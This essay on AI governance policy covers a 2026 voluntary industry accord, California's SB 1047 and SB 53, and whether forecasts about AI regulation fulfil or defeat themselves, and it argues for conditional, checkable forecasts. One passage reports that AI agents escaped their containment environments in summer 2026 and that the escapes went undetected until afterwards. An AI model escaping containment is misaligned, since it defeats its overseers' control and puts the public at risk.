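Critics also kept up their pressure. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" (Common Dreams, 2026, *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*). A week after the signing, Democrats were still pressing the White House about an AI framework that it had not made public (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a privacy advocate and the head of a technology trade group agreed that AI needed more oversight. Fiefia planned to reintroduce a bill that would make companies publish safety protocols and report incidents (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

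Some rules did weaken in 2026, but not because of the accord, which was still more than four months away when Colorado replaced its AI law in May. A privacy group said the new law lacked many important testing requirements. Both xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the old law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Displacement is most plausible inside the administration. In June Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system in which the government would examine frontier models before their release. The accord instead relies on auditors who work with the companies, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the White House "apparently went in the other direction" by signing it. Replacing government testers with these auditors would be a real loss, but the June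 system was voluntary too, and the law firm doesn't say that Trump cancelled it. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies, and a new White House group is considering how existing liability law applies to them.

Two months is a short time to judge by. Congress was in recess in October, so it could hardly have passed an AI law then anyway. The best evidence that the accord displaced binding rules would be a lawmaker who supported such rules before 29 September and then stopped supporting them, citing the accord, but no such lawmaker has come forward.

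### When pledges lead to laws

Supporters of voluntary measures can reply that weak controls often lead to stronger ones. In July 2023 President Joe Biden announced similar promises from several of the same companies. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) quotes Ben Buchanan, who helped write those promises, as saying that officials recognised that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough". That October Biden issued an executive order, under which the government created an institute to test AI models. Trump repealed the order, but the institute survived under another name. The pledges did not make Biden's officials complacent, but those officials had seen them as a first step from the beginning. Trump's accord says only that it may make sense over time to turn its steps into law.

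The companies' own safety frameworks also have a mixed record. These documents set out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Several leading companies already had such frameworks when California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. In vetoing the bill, Governor Newsom warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", though he offered no evidence that the bill would make anyone complacent. Warnings about complacency can thus be used to argue against regulation as well as for it.

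A year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. Legislators had already seen from the voluntary frameworks what such a document could contain, and Anthropic supported the bill partly because it covered practices leading companies already followed. This overlap made the law easier to pass, but it may also have kept its requirements close to what the companies were comfortable with. SB 1047 would have required more, including outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Nobody can say whether California would have passed something stronger without the voluntary frameworks.

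Relying on a framework is riskier when the company can rewrite it. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it made its promise to pause conditional on having a lead. SB 53 lets a company change its framework but requires it to publish and explain the change. Voluntary promises can also have some legal force. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and it has often done so when firms broke the privacy promises on their websites. An AI company could face a similar case if it announced independent audits and then skipped them, but not if it had never promised them.

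Visible failures have raised demand for rules on AI, as they did for nuclear inspections after Iraq. Sanger writes that the companies' layered warning systems had "clearly failed" by the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them, and that the companies discovered almost all of the escapes afterwards. Lawmakers responded with more bills. Showing that complacency caused the failures would require internal records of a company cutting its tests because it trusted its framework. The companies might equally have been working as hard as ever on a problem they did not know how to solve.

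### Comparing the two dangers

The evidence that confidence makes people complacent about AI is a little weaker than the evidence that pessimism discourages them, though both are thin. Nobody has told people that AI is under control and then measured whether they did less about it. The nearest experiments, by Battiston and colleagues and by Brodeur and colleagues, concerned optimism about what AI would do, not confidence that anyone was governing it.

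Outside AI, the evidence for complacency is better than the evidence that people give up when an outcome seems inevitable. In the carbon tax experiments, support for a stronger remedy fell by 8 to 19 points when an easy one was also on offer. Research on inevitability has mostly measured what people think of an outcome that seems certain, rather than whether they stop trying to prevent it. A researcher could adapt the carbon tax design to AI by telling a random half of a group of congressional staff about the accord, then asking the whole group whether they support licences for frontier models.

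In Washington, politicians from Blumenthal to Trump have cited futility or the race with China more often than success in governing AI. Johnson's remark about self-regulation is the clearest use of confidence to argue against government action, but he immediately warned about losing America's edge to China. Even if he had believed that the companies could not regulate themselves, he would still have had that reason to oppose a moratorium.

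## How can a verdict be stated without distorting the outcome?

An analyst who tells Congress that AI can't be governed may discourage the lawmakers who would have to govern it, while one who expresses certainty that it can be may make them complacent. The evidence for both effects is thin, but she still has to give a verdict. Suppose she privately puts the chance of effective rules by 2030 at 40%, and thinks governments would invest in enforcing them if she announced 60%. She owes her readers her real estimate, but she also wants the rules to work.

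### The case for shading a forecast

Climate scientists have argued about this for decades. In 1989 the climatologist Stephen Schneider told the magazine *Discover* that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, doubts included, but also want to prevent a disaster. He called this conflict a "double ethical bind" and said that to get public attention, "we have to offer up scary scenarios". Critics quoted him as an advocate of exaggeration. Schneider (1996) replied that they had left out his last line, in which he hoped that scientists would be both effective and honest. Climate scientists may also be tempted to play down their worst cases. RealClimate describes an argument that they do so because people need hope before they will act.

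The COVID-19 pandemic gave defenders of shading a better example. Many models predicted far more infections than occurred, largely because people changed their behaviour after hearing the predictions. In 2021 the philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen and three colleagues argued that such a model may have served the public well even though its figures were wrong. They compared it to a doctor's warning about a patient's heart that gets the patient to exercise. But they would praise a model for its effects only afterwards, and thought scientists should not choose one for the behaviour it would cause.

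Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, argues that in some cases scholars should choose in advance which model to present. His main example is the "tragedy of the commons", a model in which each country gains by polluting, whatever the others do. The UN's climate panel endorsed it with "high confidence" in 2014. The model may become true if governments conclude from it that they should keep polluting. Ortmann thinks scholars should then switch to other models that fit the evidence about as well, such as ones that count cheaper energy as a benefit of cutting emissions. He adds that staying silent wouldn't avoid the problem, because withholding a forecast also affects what people do.

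People who describe competition over AI have a similar choice between the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. But Ortmann's argument applies only where the evidence doesn't settle which model is right, so a scholar can choose the more hopeful one without saying anything she believes is false. It doesn't justify an analyst reporting a probability of 60% when she believes it is 40%.

### Why shading usually fails

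Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard replied to van Basshuysen and his colleagues that influencing people is "never a legitimate purpose for a model". Ortmann identifies four possible wrongs behind such objections. The forecaster may hide what she is doing, take over a decision that belongs to others, misdescribe the world, or impose a result that some people would reject. An analyst who secretly raised her figure to 60% could be guilty of all four.

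She would also damage trust in other forecasters. Once readers learn that analysts add 20 points to encourage them, they will subtract 20 from everyone's figures. When an honest colleague announces 60%, readers will believe 40%, and governments that need a chance of at least 50% to invest won't do so.

She can't be sure whether to slant her verdict toward confidence or alarm, since either can encourage or discourage action. Experiments on messages about AI have found small and sometimes contradictory effects, so she would be giving up accuracy for a benefit she can't predict. Van Basshuysen, in *Performative Power in Science*, grants that an exaggerated warning may occasionally prevent a disaster when an accurate one would have failed, but he regards such successes as flukes.

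An analyst may also bias a forecast without noticing, by giving more weight to studies that support the figure she thinks will help. To guard against this, Donal Khosrowi, one of van Basshuysen's colleagues, suggests the principle that an analyst's modelling choices should stay the same if her views about the best outcome change. Ortmann objects that ignoring foreseeable harm is a moral choice. He is right about publication as a whole, but an analyst can apply Khosrowi's principle to her figures and still consider their effects when she decides how to present them. For example, she might put the available remedies next to an alarming number.

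She can also tell readers that the forecast may affect the outcome. Ortmann doubts that the summary of an official report has room for this, but one sentence would often be enough. Schneider wrote versions of different lengths so that anyone who wanted the doubts in full could find them.

### What a condition changes

Analysts can often avoid much of the conflict by forecasting what would follow from each choice instead of what will happen. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified epidemic. Officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing always prevents them. As with the states that invested only when a forecast alarmed them, no single forecast can be right. But a forecaster who says there will be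 many infections without distancing and few with it will be right whatever the officials do.

A conditional forecast can stay accurate after it is published if it affects the outcome only through the action it names. Suppose an analyst writes that rules for AI have a 70% chance of success if governments pay for inspectors and a 20% chance if they don't. Publishing those figures may change whether governments pay, but it need not change either figure. If her report also taught companies how to hide their data centres from inspectors, the 70% figure would no longer hold.

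Ortmann points out that repeating a conditional forecast can also change the threshold it describes. An economist might correctly say that a bank will fail if 10% of its customers withdraw their money. If she keeps repeating this on television, customers may become so nervous that withdrawals by 5% are enough to start a run. Similarly, an analyst who keeps repeating that an AI treaty would collapse after one serious violation may make governments quicker to abandon it over a minor one. Conditional forecasts are safer when one person or government controls the condition, as the heart patient does, than when it depends on what many people expect of one another.

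Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because only one of the conditions comes about. Scoring them can reward pessimism, as scoring a single forecast can. Suppose the true chance of success is 70% if governments invest and 5% if they don't. If the forecaster is honest, governments invest, and the expected squared gap between her forecast and the outcome is 0.21. If she says the chance is 5% either way, they don't invest, the expected squared gap is only about 0.05, and nobody finds out that she was wrong about investment.

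An expert can protect her forecasting record by calling AI ungovernable, as long as people believe her. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring generally fails to encourage correct forecasts when the forecasts affect the outcome. One of their remedies is to reward the forecaster partly for how well the decision turns out. With AI, the results may take years to appear, so it may be more practical to have other experts examine the forecaster's reasons for each figure before anyone acts on it.

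### boyd's case against deterministic thinking

A verdict can include a condition and still be deterministic. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the technology researcher danah boyd defines determinism as the belief that if we do one thing, a particular outcome must follow. She would therefore call "If governments sign a treaty, AI will be safe" deterministic. Her definition applies equally to the claims that AI will free people from drudgery and that it will destroy democracy.

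boyd, who writes her name in lower case, faults enthusiasts and critics alike, and thinks that both have reasons to talk this way. Venture capitalists want to hear certainty in a sales pitch, while alarming predictions appeal to the people who fund critics and make good opinion pieces. She doesn't conclude that anything could happen. In her view a new technology or law makes some futures likelier and others less likely, as chemotherapy does for a patient, and how much it does so depends on the circumstances. A careful doctor gives the patient odds, watches how the treatment goes and changes it if necessary.

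She also accepts that confident stories about the future can be useful. Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi studied scientists and engineers at NASA who projected their current work far into the future as if the path were certain, and found that this helped teams work together. Chip makers' shared roadmaps did something similar. But tight budgets and political pressure restrain NASA, and boyd thinks that AI companies face few such checks except damage to their reputations. That is partly why critics answer the companies' optimistic stories with pessimistic ones.

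The comparison boyd makes between the two sides leaves out an important difference. A company that predicts its products will transform every office wants to be right, while many of those who warn of a catastrophe hope to be wrong and say how people could prevent it. A warning that comes with a remedy isn't deterministic, however frightening it is. boyd also gives no evidence that deterministic talk causes the distrust she blames on it, and her advice to begin with curiosity won't help a senator decide how to vote this year.

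Her most practical suggestion is to check predictions. She asks why, if pundits predict that AI will disrupt an industry, nobody has built a way to see whether it is happening. People can check a prediction only if it says what will happen and by when.

### Two verdicts rewritten

"AI cannot be governed" does neither. It also combines a claim about what inspectors and engineers could do with a claim about what governments are willing to do. An analyst who believed it could write this instead (all the figures are invented):

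> If the United States and China have not agreed by the end of 2028 to limit training runs and admit inspectors, there is an 85% chance that by the end of 2030 some company will train a model with ten times the computing power of any run known in 2026. If they have agreed, the chance is 40%. The chance that they will agree is 10%, but it would be 30% if either government offered the other equal limits.

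A reader can check by the end of 2028 whether there is an agreement, and usually by 2030 whether anyone has trained such a model. One result won't prove much, since something with an 85% chance fails to happen about one time in seven. But the figures also show where the pessimism comes from. Combined, they give an overall chance of such a model of about 80%. Suppose a colleague thinks an agreement is as likely as not, but that it would lower the chance of such a model only from 85% to 76%. Her overall figure is also about 80%. Both might say that AI can't be governed, but the analyst should recommend diplomacy, and her colleague should recommend research on better inspections.

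The estimate of whether governments will agree is the one most likely to affect the outcome, so the analyst has to consider who will read it. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, argues that a prediction can defeat or fulfil itself only in relation to particular people who believe it and act on it. In an old example he discusses, an economist predicts a glut of wheat, so farmers plant other crops and the glut never comes. If the forecast had reached only bakers, it would probably have come true. Van Basshuysen similarly says that a forecast's power depends on how many people it reaches, whether they accept it, and whether it is relevant to them.

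In the rewritten verdict, the beliefs of the two presidents and their advisers matter most. When briefing the American president, the analyst should leave out the 10%, because it partly predicts his own decision. She should instead tell him how likely China is to accept if he makes an offer. Senator Blumenthal could likewise have told his colleagues in 2023 what a pause would achieve and how many votes it needed, instead of predicting that they wouldn't pass one. A newspaper's readers control neither government, so the analyst can give them all the figures. Epidemiologists often give no probability for the conditions in their projections, according to *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections*, but readers who aren't given a figure will guess one.

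The analyst should also say what would change her mind. She might write that she would lower her estimate from 30% to 5% if China refused equal limits with inspections.

"AI can be governed like nuclear technology" needs different repairs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the superpowers keep their weapons, its inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme, and nine countries now have the bomb. The sentence doesn't say which part of this record AI would share, or whether nine would count as success. An optimist could write (again with invented figures):

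> If the leading AI countries accept the same limits as everyone else, and inspectors can visit undeclared data centres, then in 2030 inspectors will have an 80% chance of detecting a forbidden training run within three months. If they can visit only declared sites, the chance will be 30%. Both figures assume that governments keep paying for research on detecting hidden runs.

Much of this can be tested before anyone signs a treaty. A company could hide 20 mock training runs in its data centres and invite inspectors to look for them. Finding only six would be strong evidence against the claim of 80%. The test would not show whether the leading countries would accept limits on themselves, and the nuclear treaty gives little reason to think they would.

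The reader can also judge whether 80% is good enough. Inspectors with an independent 80% chance of catching each of five forbidden runs would catch all five only about a third of the time. Other countries can try to deter a state that evades inspectors and builds a nuclear bomb, but they may not get a second chance if one uncontrolled AI system can cause a catastrophe. The last sentence of the rewritten verdict is meant to discourage complacency by making the optimism depend on work that governments have yet to do.

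Schneider considered "what can happen" and "what are the odds" scientific questions, and "what to do" a choice about values. With either rewritten verdict, a government would still have to decide whether safer AI is worth giving up some of the technology's benefits, or letting foreign inspectors into the country's data centres.

### Is "self-fulfilling" a way to avoid an argument?

Someone who says China would never accept limits may complain that critics call his claim self-fulfilling because they can't show it is false. The complaint is often fair. A critic who calls a claim self-fulfilling is describing its effect on the world, which is not evidence against it, and even concedes that it may come true. The critic also needs evidence about who believed the claim, what they did because of it, and what would have happened otherwise.

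Forecasters can misuse the idea that predictions affect outcomes to excuse their own failed predictions. Ortmann warns that people could defend any bad epidemic model by saying it would have been right if the public hadn't reacted. An optimist whose treaty failed could likewise blame the people who doubted it. Both excuses are weaker if the forecaster said beforehand what would happen with and without the reaction.

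A claim can also bring about an outcome that would have happened anyway. BMJ's *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (2021) discusses a patient who dies because of a prognosis and the way others use it. The article calls the prophecy "transformative" if he could have lived and "operative" if he would have died regardless, and counts both as self-fulfilling. By that standard, if a president never proposes a treaty because his advisers say China would refuse, their advice is self-fulfilling even if China would have refused. The advisers would be partly responsible for the lack of a treaty, but that would not show they were wrong about China.

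It does mean nobody will learn whether they were right. King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling predictions lead to feedback loops when nobody holds forecasters accountable and corrects their mistakes. If doctors stop treating every patient with a certain prognosis, they never see which ones would have recovered, and the deaths seem to confirm the prognosis. A president who doubts his advisers can avoid this by offering China equal limits with inspections. If China refuses, the advisers will have much better evidence than they have now.
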